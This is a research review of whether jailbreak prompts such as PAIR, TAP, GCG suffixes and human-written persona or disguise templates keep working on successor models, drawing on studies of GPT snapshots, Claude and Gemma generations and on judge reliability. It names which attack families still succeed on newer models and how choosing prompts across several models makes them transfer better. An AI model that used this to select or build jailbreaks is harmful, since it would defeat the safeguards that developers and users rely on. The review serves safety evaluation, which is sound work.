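*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* provides evidence against a single shared weakness. Kirch, Field and Casper collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and used them to train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed using only the model's representations of the prompt. They could do this for the kinds of attack they were trained on, but not for other families of attack.

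If all jailbreaks worked by triggering the same internal change, a probe that detected the change in one family should have detected it in the others. The result suggests that different families work through different features. Angell similarly said in his talk that some attacks probably rely on a different mechanism from others.

This is consistent with the finding on similar models, because Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe carries over between attacks, not whether a prompt carries over between models. Each family of attacks could exploit its own weakness, and several models could share each weakness. But the probe result does mean that the transfer rate of PAIR's prompts is a poor guide to the transfer rate of other attacks, such as ciphers.

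### What this predicts for a successor model

A developer can build a successor either by keeping the base model (the network after its initial training on large amounts of text) and redoing only the later training that teaches it to chat and to refuse, or by training a new base model. None of these studies compares the two cases, so the predictions below are inferences. Angell's 20 models include successive generations of Llama and Gemma, but the published results don't separate them.

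If the successor keeps the same base model, it should represent harmless text much as its predecessor did. Old prompts should then rank in roughly the same order of effectiveness. The results on vision-language models are consistent with this, since transfer seemed stronger between models with the same underlying language model.

An audience member at Angell's talk objected that Llama before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations but refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such a counterexample was possible, but replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, which makes a correlation based on them more impressive. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the objection may apply to a successor built on the same base model. Its similarity score could be very high while almost none of the old prompts work.

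Lin and colleagues' measurements show that later training can change how much each word of a prompt influences a model. In Llama-2-7B without safety training, all five words of the bomb request had about the same influence, but in the chat version, two words accounted for 58% of the influence. If the overfitting account is right, a prompt tuned to the old model could therefore fail on the new one even though both have the same base model.

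If the developer trains a new base model, it will probably be less similar to the old one, and a prompt's strength on the old model should become a less reliable guide to its success on the new one. If the overfitting account is right, prompts fitted closely to the old parameters, such as GCG's token strings, should lose the most effectiveness. PAIR's prompts should lose less, especially if the new model learns from much the same data, as in the PAIR conjecture. None of these accounts implies that prompts would fail completely, because some dissimilar models in Angell's study still had predictable transfer.

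In both cases, the probe results suggest that some families of attack could work better than others on a successor. It might refuse nearly all the old PAIR prompts but still comply with old prompts from another family, or the reverse.

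## Did the prompts survive updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept older ones available alongside newer ones for a time, so researchers could send the same prompts to successive versions and see what each update changed. This was the first natural experiment on whether jailbreak prompts keep working after a model is updated, since OpenAI made the changes and the researchers only measured them. Both models are now several generations behind OpenAI's current ones, so the pattern matters more than the individual success rates.

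Four studies used these snapshots. Most human-written jailbreaks stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but new searches kept finding others that worked. It is less certain whether old PAIR and TAP prompts still worked, because two research groups tracked these attacks across versions but neither made clear whether it reused old prompts or ran the search again.

### Human-written prompts on three GPT-3.5 snapshots

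In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts into 131 "communities". They tested 55 prompts from the 11 major communities and 129 drawn at random from the rest.

The study combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits, 30 on each of 13 topics such as malware, fraud and legal advice. For the 55 major prompts, the 107,250 samples work out to five tries per question with each prompt. An answer counted as a success only if it gave what the question asked for, so a general description of the topic was a failure.

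The researchers replayed these prompts, unchanged, on the GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

| Snapshot | Plain questions | Major communities: average | Major communities: best prompt | Other communities: average | Other communities: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
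| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

On the March snapshot, 37 of the 55 major prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time. The June update changed little, but in November, 39 of the 55 (70.9%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before.

The November average is 15% of the March average for the major communities and 25% for the others. People wrote the prompts over a year, against whichever version of ChatGPT was live at the time, so the March version was not the source model for all of them. The percentages are therefore not strictly retention ratios.

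All three snapshots of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the plain questions, so the model had not become stricter about the questions themselves. By November, it was four times as likely to answer a plain question as one with a major-community jailbreak attached.

Shen and colleagues then attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and the November snapshot still refused. They don't report how many prompts or questions they tried, but a refusal to add 1 and 1 can only be a reaction to the jailbreak text. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, which suggests a patch more than a general gain in robustness.

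Three prompts from the smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time despite the safeguard. Rewording the major prompts raised their average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Those higher rates don't come from simply replaying old prompts, since it took about seven to ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's original rate on the new snapshot.

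### New prompts for each snapshot

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared a replay with a fresh run on the same 390 questions and the same three snapshots. The replay used 24 of the human-written prompts for each question, and a question counted as jailbroken if any of them worked. In the fresh run, the target model itself reworded the question, up to 25 times, until the judge accepted an answer. This search is simpler than PAIR's because the rewriting model isn't given the answers to earlier attempts or their scores.

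The replayed prompts succeeded for 77.2% of questions on the March snapshot, 66.1% on June's and 51.3% on November's. The fresh run stayed above 80% on all three, so OpenAI's November changes did not stop this search from finding jailbreaks.

That result doesn't show that the March rewrites would still have worked on the November snapshot, because Takemoto made new ones for each snapshot and reported no replay of the old ones. The replayed prompts were also both older and written by people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of authorship. Replaying the machine-written March prompts on the November snapshot would have separated them.

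The human-written prompts lost only a third of their success here, compared with 85% in the test by Shen and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the counting rule, which requires only one success in 24 attempts. Some questions also need no jailbreak. The November snapshot answered 34.4% of the plain questions at least once in 25 tries.

The judges probably differed too. Shen and colleagues found a success rate of 41.6% for plain questions on the same snapshot, averaged over single tries. Takemoto's rate was lower, although 25 chances per question should have made it higher. The two studies' results for June also differ, with one finding a fall of 1 to 3 points and the other a fall of 11. Their rates are best compared only within each study.

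Takemoto also ran PAIR, but only on the November versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same model served as attacker and target. The test used the forbidden questions and 50 requests for harmful behaviour from the PAIR paper.

| Target model (November 2023) | Requests | Plain request | Human-written prompts | PAIR fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Forbidden questions | 34.4% | 51.3% | 72.8% |
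| GPT-4 | Forbidden questions | 46.9% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 harmful behaviours | – | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 50 harmful behaviours | – | 2% | 88% |

These figures show how often PAIR succeeded against the November models, but without PAIR results for March or June, they can't show whether the updates made its search harder. The 50 harmful behaviours are the better measure, since the models freely answer many of the forbidden questions. On GPT-4, the human-written prompts worked for one of the 50 requests and a fresh PAIR run worked for 44. A test that only replayed the human-written prompts would have made this GPT-4 snapshot look almost immune to jailbreaks.

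On GPT-4, the human-written prompts did worse than the forbidden questions asked plainly. Takemoto suggests this is because people had written many of the prompts for GPT-3.5. But in the main test by Shen and colleagues, the 55 major prompts averaged 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a poor fit to GPT-4 probably isn't the whole explanation. The November version of GPT-4 may have had a safeguard similar to GPT-3.5's.

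### PAIR and TAP through the February 2024 update

Chu and colleagues tested a set of black-box attacks, including PAIR and TAP, every two weeks on the models that OpenAI served under the general names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. During the testing period, on 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched gpt-3.5-turbo from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, skipping the November version.

The name gpt-4 pointed to the June 2023 snapshot throughout, so the nearly flat results for GPT-4 do not show whether prompts survive a change of version. They are more useful as a control. The only declines were slight ones, for a handwritten template and an attack that encodes the question. Chu and colleagues suspect small unannounced updates, but random variation could also explain declines of that size.

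For GPT-3.5, they report that every attack except PAIR declined after the switch, which seems to conflict with their statement that GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP remained relatively stable. GPTFuzz is an automated attack that randomly varies handwritten templates.

Both descriptions can be true if PAIR held up and GPTFuzz and TAP declined only slightly. Chu and colleagues describe the handwritten prompts and most of the attacks that encode or translate the question as effectively mitigated, so these declined much more. Chu and colleagues give no percentages in their discussion of the test, so the size of TAP's decline is unknown.

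The group's main GPT-3.5 results, including the 62% for a fresh PAIR run, probably date from before the switch. A popular handwritten template still succeeded for 99% of questions in those results, which would be hard to explain if the model already blocked most such prompts.

Chu and colleagues do not state whether they saved PAIR's prompts or generated new ones every two weeks, so it is also unclear what PAIR's stability means. They had time to generate new ones, as in their main experiments, since PAIR took about 12 hours for the whole question set and TAP about 13. If they reused saved prompts, PAIR's stability shows that those prompts survived the update, but if they generated new ones, it shows only that the search still worked on the new version.

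This uncertainty hardly affects the handwritten templates, because their text is the same in a replay and a fresh run. Their decline is therefore a replay result, and it agrees with what Shen and colleagues found on the November snapshot.

PAIR's prompts may be harder for a safeguard to recognise. The human-written jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, and many people used the same text. On GPT-3.5, the successful PAIR prompts that Takemoto measured averaged only 20 words longer than the original question. PAIR also writes a separate prompt for each question, so there is no common template to block.

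Another experiment by Chu and colleagues supports this explanation. They placed Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreak prompts, in front of their eight target models. It reduced the average success rate of the handwritten prompts almost to zero, but lowered PAIR's only from 61% to 53% and TAP's from 64% to 59%.

However, Prompt-Guard also cut GPTFuzz's success rate from 55% to 1%, whereas GPTFuzz remained fairly effective after OpenAI's update. Either OpenAI's safeguard detected fewer variations of the handwritten templates than Prompt-Guard did, or GPTFuzz could search again on the new version and find variations that worked.

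### Later snapshots that refused less

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) has the widest comparison of versions. Since being extended to newer models, it covers three snapshots of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4o. The team used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP with forbidden questions from Chu and colleagues' set, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

They report two scores, both refusal rates. The Clean Test Score is the share of plain forbidden questions that a model refuses, and the Robust Test Score is the share of jailbreak prompts that it refuses. Higher is safer, the opposite of an attack success rate, so a Robust Test Score of 0.8 corresponds to a success rate of about 20%.

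Liu and colleagues combine the two in a performance drop rate:

(Clean Test Score − Robust Test Score) / Clean Test Score

A smaller drop on this measure does not always mean that a model refuses more jailbreak prompts. Suppose one model refuses 50% of plain questions and 45% of jailbreak prompts, while another refuses 90% and 72%. The first has a relative drop of 10% and the second a relative drop of 20%, although the second refuses far more jailbreak prompts. The researchers attribute the small drops of two GPT-4 snapshots to low refusal rates on both scores. The Robust Test Score is the better guide to how a snapshot handled PAIR and TAP.

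| Model | Snapshots in order | Highest refusal rate for PAIR and TAP | Latest snapshot compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024 | November 2023 | Worse |
| GPT-4 | June 2023, November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | January 2024 | Worse |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, August 2024, November 2024 | November 2024 | Is the best |

GPT-4o was the only model whose latest snapshot was its safest. On GPT-3.5, the November version refused the most jailbreak prompts for all three attacks, and the next version, from January, was weaker. On GPT-4, the January version did best against all three attacks. The later April version did worse than January's on each attack and refused the fewest GPTFuzz prompts of the four GPT-4 versions.

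The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused the fewest PAIR and TAP prompts. It also refused only 53.7% of the plain questions, so it answered almost half of them without any jailbreak. Liu and colleagues point out that people got this version by default if they asked for GPT-4 without naming a snapshot.

Small differences between snapshots deserve little weight. Chu and colleagues found that the same GPT-4 snapshot answered 38% of plain questions, compared with the 46% implied here, even though both studies took their questions from the same source and used GPT-4 as the judge. Some of the gap may arise because one study counted refusals and the other counted successful answers. These two studies and the one on human-written prompts come from the same research centre, CISPA in Germany, and have several authors in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would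 be.

Liu and colleagues describe the origin of their jailbreak prompts in two ways. In the overview of their method, other models generate the prompts, which then go to every version of the target, so the same prompts would be reused. In their account of the jailbreak attacks, the attacker model refines each prompt using the target's own answers, which would mean running the attack again on each version.

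If the test replayed old prompts, more of the same PAIR and TAP prompts worked on the January version of GPT-3.5 than on the November one. If it generated new prompts, the search became more successful again. Either way, resistance to PAIR and TAP fell as well as rose between versions. An old prompt that fails on one successor could therefore work on the next, but only replaying individual prompts would show how often this happens.

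### What made the November version refuse more?

The November version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant to jailbreaks but the worst at ordinary classification tasks. When asked to classify sentences as positive or negative without being shown examples, it was right 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. It often failed to answer in the required format, which accounts for at least some of the errors.

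Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused the decline. They cite an OpenAI announcement from the time, but it is weak evidence about the GPT-3.5 snapshot because it introduced GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build.

To test the idea on a model they could train, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 safety examples.

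| Input | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forbidden questions | 31.2% | 81.2% |
| GPTFuzz prompts | 13.7% | 43.8% |
| PAIR prompts | 16.9% | 86.3% |
| TAP prompts | 15.6% | 90.6% |

General safety training was enough to make the model refuse most PAIR and TAP prompts, but GPTFuzz prompts, which derive from handwritten templates, still jailbroke it more than half the time. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the same positive-or-negative task from 83.8% to 52.2%, so safety training can harm unrelated abilities. The researchers suspected that this had happened to the November snapshot.

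In the replay by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 treated plain questions as it had before, but the handwritten jailbreaks largely stopped working. General safety training of the kind used on Qwen2 doesn't easily explain that pattern. However, Liu and colleagues, using different questions, found that the November version refused more plain questions than the other two GPT-3.5 snapshots. OpenAI may have changed both the model's safety training and its defences against known prompts in the same update.

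## What happens when a fixed set of jailbreak prompts is run on later models?

According to the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers can load the PAIR prompts stored in JailbreakBench by attack and source model, along with the attack's settings and original success rate. Re-testing them on a current model would need little more than these files, a few hundred queries and a judge. However, no re-test of these prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so their transfer rate on such models is unknown.

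Other evidence is also limited. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* notes that the work on GCG, PAIR and TAP targets individual models and doesn't cover how weaknesses carry over between generations. Jin and colleagues saved PAIR's prompts and replayed them, but on models from 2023.

Recent benchmarks tend to rerun attacks instead of reusing a fixed set of prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) has so far turned 30 published attacks into working software and tests them on ten models. Its developers object that a frozen set of attacks misses everything published after the set's release. That is a good reason to rerun attacks for finding a model's current weaknesses, but only a frozen set keeps the prompts constant while the model changes.

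Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a small version of PAIR afresh on three open-weight models, with at most nine answers per request. Whether PAIR succeeded more often on Llama-2 or the much newer Qwen3 depended on the judge. With a judge that applied StrongREJECT's criteria, PAIR succeeded for 8% of 50 requests on Llama-2 and 20% on Qwen3. With a fine-tuned classifier, the rates were 60% and 34%.

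The best remaining evidence comes from fixed sets of prompts that researchers built for other purposes.

### JailMeter's 660 prompts

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same 660 prompts on 12 models, four Llama models and eight GPT models. They wrote ten harmful questions in each of six categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit acts, and applied 11 attack methods to each question. The methods include handwritten templates, requests disguised as programming tasks and attacks spread over several turns. They also include PAIR but not TAP.

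The paper used either Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini to generate the prompts. Attacks that need gradients had to use Llama-2, but the paper does not state which model PAIR used. This matters because PAIR rarely succeeds on Llama-2, so prompts it generated with that model would show little about how well working jailbreaks transfer.

Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved. The trend combines all the methods, so it can't be used to calculate a retention ratio for PAIR. Individual results are also imprecise because each method supplied only 60 prompts. If 12 of them work on a model, the measured success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%.

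The prompts also had low success rates on some small models, but for a different reason. These models couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and gave confused or irrelevant answers, which the judge correctly counted as failures. Larger models followed the instructions better, so they could be easier to jailbreak. Comparing success rates across generations can therefore miss improvements in safety training. If an old model was too weak to follow a prompt and its successor can follow it but is trained to refuse, the success rate is low on both.

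As with the GPT snapshots, newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with new attacks and counted an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. Across the two attack families used on all three models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. The two Fable models differed most on one-shot persuasion, which involves no search and no feedback from the target and succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

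### Semantic drift

For some attacks, Huang and colleagues measured much lower success rates than the original papers had reported. They attribute this partly to semantic drift in methods that restate a request, split it up or rewrite it repeatedly. Each rewrite can move the prompt further from the original harmful question. Eventually the model may answer because the prompt no longer asks for anything harmful.

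A request for instructions for stealing someone's identity might, after several rewrites, become a request for a story about a detective who investigates identity theft. The model willingly writes the story, which contains no instructions. A judge that looks for willingness would count this as a success, but one that compares the answer with the original request would not.

PAIR's prompts can drift in this way because its loop keeps whatever prompt the judge accepts. Making the request harmless is an easy way to avoid a refusal, so a lenient judge will tend to select drifted prompts. Many PAIR prompts succeed in the first or second round, so they have less opportunity to drift through rewriting, although even a first draft can depart from the original request.

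Drift can also make replayed prompts seem to transfer better than they do. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 40 prompts on an old model, and 10 of them have drifted into harmless requests. A newer model answers those 10 but complies with only 6 of the 30 that are still harmful. The lenient judge counts 16 of 40 prompts as transferring, or 40%, while a strict judge that excludes the drifted prompts counts 6 of 30, or 20%.

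Conversely, comparing the strict judge's success rate with the one in the original paper can make the newer model look safer than it is. The rate would fall even if the newer model were no safer, because the strict judge rejects the drifted prompts that the original judge accepted. This is another reason to score both models' answers with the same judge.

### Six judges on the same answers

To test judges on difficult cases, Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini that contained no refusal phrases. People then labelled an answer as a jailbreak only if the model had understood the harmful question and answered it completely. Of these answers, 73 met that standard.

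Their own judge, also called JailMeter, tries to remove the effects of drift and other irrelevant material. It divides an answer into pieces, picks those that relate to the original question and revises the selection until it is relevant and concise. It then judges only the selected text.

In the table below, precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the 73 jailbreaks that the judge found.

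| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| JailMeter, smaller version | 95.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 80.3% | 53.4% | 84.9% |
| Refusal filter followed by Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a judge that labeled every answer as not a jailbreak would be right on 257 of 330 answers, or 77.9%. The method with Llama Guard, the classifier that Chao and colleagues used as PAIR's judge, has the same accuracy and found no jailbreaks.

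By contrast, JailbreakRadar's judge counts too many answers as jailbreaks. Its figures imply that it counted 305 of the 330 answers, of which people agreed with only 72. Chu and colleagues used this judge in their transfer tests, where it matched human labels on 95% of a different sample. The disagreement is partly over what counts as success. Mu explains that JailbreakRadar accepts incomplete or fictionalised information if it is relevant to the harmful question, whereas Huang and colleagues require a complete answer. The judge's 233 false positives are therefore not all plain mistakes, but they would greatly inflate an estimate of how often models fully comply.

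Huang and colleagues used the smaller version of JailMeter to score the 12 models. They had trained it on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, and its 95.2% accuracy was also measured on GPT-4o-mini's answers. JailMeter may make more mistakes on models that write differently, which weakens comparisons across the series.

Mu's September 2026 comparison of six judging methods used these 330 JailMeter answers and JailbreakQR, a set of 400 answers from Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that includes refusals and counts partial successes as jailbreaks. JADES, which divides the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the JailMeter answers and 92.3% of the JailbreakQR answers. StrongREJECT came second on both, at 93.0% and 89.5%, followed by HarmBench's classifier.

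JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same paper, so shared assumptions could explain JADES's result on that set, but they cannot explain its first place on the JailMeter answers. Mu's test did not reproduce the 97.3% that JailMeter scored on its own dataset, and no method in that test exceeded 95.2%.

Much of the difference probably comes from which language model carries out the judging instructions. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for most methods, while Mu used an uncensored Qwen model for every method except HarmBench's classifier. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.2%. StrongREJECT's results varied even more, as it detected about a quarter of the jailbreaks with GPT-4o-mini and none with GPT-5.1, but ranked second of the six methods with Mu's Qwen model.

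A replay therefore needs the same judging model and the same instructions for both targets. If a laboratory scores the old and new models' answers in different years, an upgrade to the judge in between could by itself lower the measured success rate. Neither human-labelled set contains answers from 2025 or 2026 models, so it is also unknown how often these judges err on such answers.

### Which old prompts stopped working

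*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports separate results for different kinds of old prompt. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six models without added defences, using JailbreakBench's 100 requests and the HarmBench judge. They counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed number of tries succeeded. They also sent the plain requests the same number of times, a control missing from PAIR's original transfer table.

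| Prompts | Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Persona template: DAN | 5 | 95% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Persona template: AIM | 5 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request | 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 100% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Disguise template: CodeAttack | 36 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 24% |
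| Disguise template: SeqBreak | 36 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |

The persona templates, which ask the model to play a character without restrictions, almost never worked on the two newer models and did worse than the plain requests. Luo and Han say this is probably because of safety training against fixed personas. GCG's suffixes worked for almost every request on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but for 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

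The disguise templates, which present the request as a different kind of task, remained far more effective. Both still succeeded for nearly every request on GPT-4o, and SeqBreak succeeded for 60% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4. The result of replaying a fixed set on these newer models would therefore depend heavily on which of these prompts it included. Luo and Han turned off the models' reasoning for these tests, so the results may not apply when the same models reason before answering.

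Repetition alone can also raise the success rate of plain requests. Raising the number of tries from 5 to 80 increased the rate from 58% to 98% on Vicuna, but only from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect on Llama-2, which complied with none of 50 plain requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, half succeeded at least once, according to their StrongREJECT judge. A fixed prompt can therefore seem to work much better in one study than in another simply because the researchers sent it more often.

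The attacks also included TAP, with up to 80 queries per request. It succeeded for 36% of requests on GPT-4o and 17% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 11% and 9% for the plain requests. On Vicuna, it succeeded for 75%, below the 98% from repeating the plain request 80 times. TAP is a search method, so these rates don't show how well its old prompts work on newer models.

### Prompts selected on several models

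Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a fixed set of prompts that also worked on many models they had not used to build it, including newer ones. Their method, JBDistill, is meant to produce a safety benchmark that uses the same prompts for every model but is easy to renew. They started with 200 harmful requests and ran four published attacks, including TAP, on four small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They then tried the resulting prompts on all four development models and kept 500 as the benchmark.

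The selection rule made a large difference. The next table gives averages over ten models that had no part in building the benchmark.

| Prompts in the benchmark | Successful prompts | Requests with at least one success | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP prompts only | 52.4% | 66.1% | 98.5% |
| Random choice from all four attacks | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Ranked by number of development models jailbroken | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
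| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% |

Ranking the prompts by the number of development models they jailbroke raised the success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%. But the ranking left out 22.5% of the original requests, presumably those on which the models were hardest to jailbreak. As a result, the share of requests with at least one success hardly changed. The last row is better evidence that selection found stronger prompts, because every request remains in the benchmark and the results are well above those of random choice by both measures.

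PAIR, by contrast, stops at the first prompt that gets one accepted answer from one model. Success on four models is much stronger evidence than success on one that a prompt exploits a weakness the models share.

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose one prompt in ten is broad and works on any given model 90% of the time, the other nine work only 20% of the time, and each prompt's results on different models are independent. Of the prompts that work on one model, a third are broad, and 43% will work on a new model. Of those that work on all four development models, 98% are broad, and 88% will work on a new model. The second set transfers about twice as often, even though the new model is equally hard to jailbreak in both cases.

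*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers evidence that testing on a single model is a poor way to find the best jailbreak prompt. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models, including groups trained from scratch on the same data with different random seeds, and tested them all on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Some prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 templates. When two models were pretrained separately, even on the same data, the template that worked best on one was also the best on the other only 27% of the time. When they shared a base model and differed only in the random order of their later training, the best template matched 67% of the time.

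However, a group of strong prompts can transfer well even when the single best prompt changes. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on another model pretrained separately on the same data. The study tested models with about a billion parameters and measured only whether they refused, so the result may not hold for complete harmful answers from large commercial models.

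The study is also relevant to the two kinds of successor discussed earlier, those that keep the old base model and those that replace it. Across all the prompts, models with the same base had almost identical weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs. But the two models in the main comparison received the same safety training except for the order of the examples, whereas a company that keeps its base model usually changes the safety training.

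Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranked prompts on 13 models, including larger and newer relatives of the development models, models from other families, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. The success rate on ten of them exceeded the average on the development models, though that average was lowered by Llama-2, an unusually cautious model. The prompts succeeded 97.4% of the time on Gemma-3 12B, a newer generation than the Gemma-2 model used to select them. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark without any Gemma model, the rate was still 96.8%, so fitting to that family does not fully explain the result.

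According to the paper, the prompts had a success rate above 60% on every model in this test, including o1. But it also lists a rate of 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama-3 with extra training against jailbreaks. Prompts that worked on many ordinary models were evidently not much use against that defence. The newest commercial model tested, o1, is several generations behind OpenAI's current ones, so the results don't show whether the same 500 prompts would still work today.

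## How much transfers between successive generations of one open model family?

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, took the jailbreak prompts found on each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and sent them unchanged to the other three. This produced a full replay matrix, which the work on PAIR lacks. Mitra found the prompts with MAP-Elites rather than a PAIR loop. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary method that repeatedly alters and recombines earlier prompts and keeps the ones that score best.

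The study has two versions, which report different amounts of transfer. The figures below come from the corrected version of November 2026, unless stated otherwise.

### The archive and the replay

PAIR returns one prompt per request, while MAP-Elites fills a grid of prompts. Each cell stands for one combination of an attack strategy (such as role-play), a text encoding (including none) and a harm category, and it holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The requests come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The grid has 288 cells, but Mitra lists only seven harm categories, so at most 252 can be filled. The finished collection is called an archive.

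The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which scored every answer during both the search and the replay:

| Answer | Score | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | No |
| Neither harmful nor relevant to the request | 0.1 | No |
| Relevant but not harmful | 0.3 | No |
| Harmful but not relevant | 0.7 | Yes |
| Harmful and relevant | 1 | Yes |

Each cell in an archive keeps its highest-scoring prompt even if that prompt never worked, so an archive contains many failures. The scoring also ranks a relevant, harmless answer above a refusal, so when the search finds no prompt that draws a harmful reply, it tends to fill the cell with one that draws a harmless reply.

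Mitra ran the search three times on each model, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 200 rounds of 50 prompts. This produced 12 archives, and Mitra replayed each one on the three other generations, for a total of 36 replays.

Results sometimes differed greatly between seeds. In the three Gemma 4 archives, the success rates for copyright requests were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so a single search run would have shown either a serious weakness or almost none.

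### Replay against a new search

| Model | Parameters | New search on this model | Prompts replayed from other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

For every pair of different generations, replayed prompts succeeded between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time. Prompts from Gemma 3, the model on which the search did best, succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Their retention ratio is 2.4 / 33.7, or about 7%.

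Both of those rates are shares of the whole archive, including the two thirds of prompts that had failed on Gemma 3. In a full archive of 252 prompts, about 85 would have worked on Gemma 3 and about 6 on Gemma 4. Some of those 6 may have failed on Gemma 3, so at most about 7% of the prompts that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 2.4% has a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the three seeds, and shifting it by one standard deviation either way would put the ratio anywhere from 1% to 13%. The 33.7% appears to come from the search itself, since the replays used only other models. Running the archive on Gemma 3 a second time might have given a lower rate and therefore a higher ratio.

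A new search on Gemma 4 succeeded for 12.3% of the archive, about five times the rate of prompts replayed from Gemma 3. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, success fell by 93% when measured by replay and by 64% when measured by a new search.

### Newer prompts on older models

Gemma 4's greater safety does not seem to be the only reason the old prompts failed on it, because prompts from newer models also transferred poorly to older ones. No archive from another generation, including Gemma 4's, succeeded more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with a new search. On Gemma 1, the oldest model, prompts from later generations succeeded at most 7.9% of the time.

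Transfer is therefore low partly because the prompts are fitted to one model, whether they are moved from an older generation to a newer one or the reverse. Any internal representations the generations share were not enough to make most of these prompts work on the other generation.

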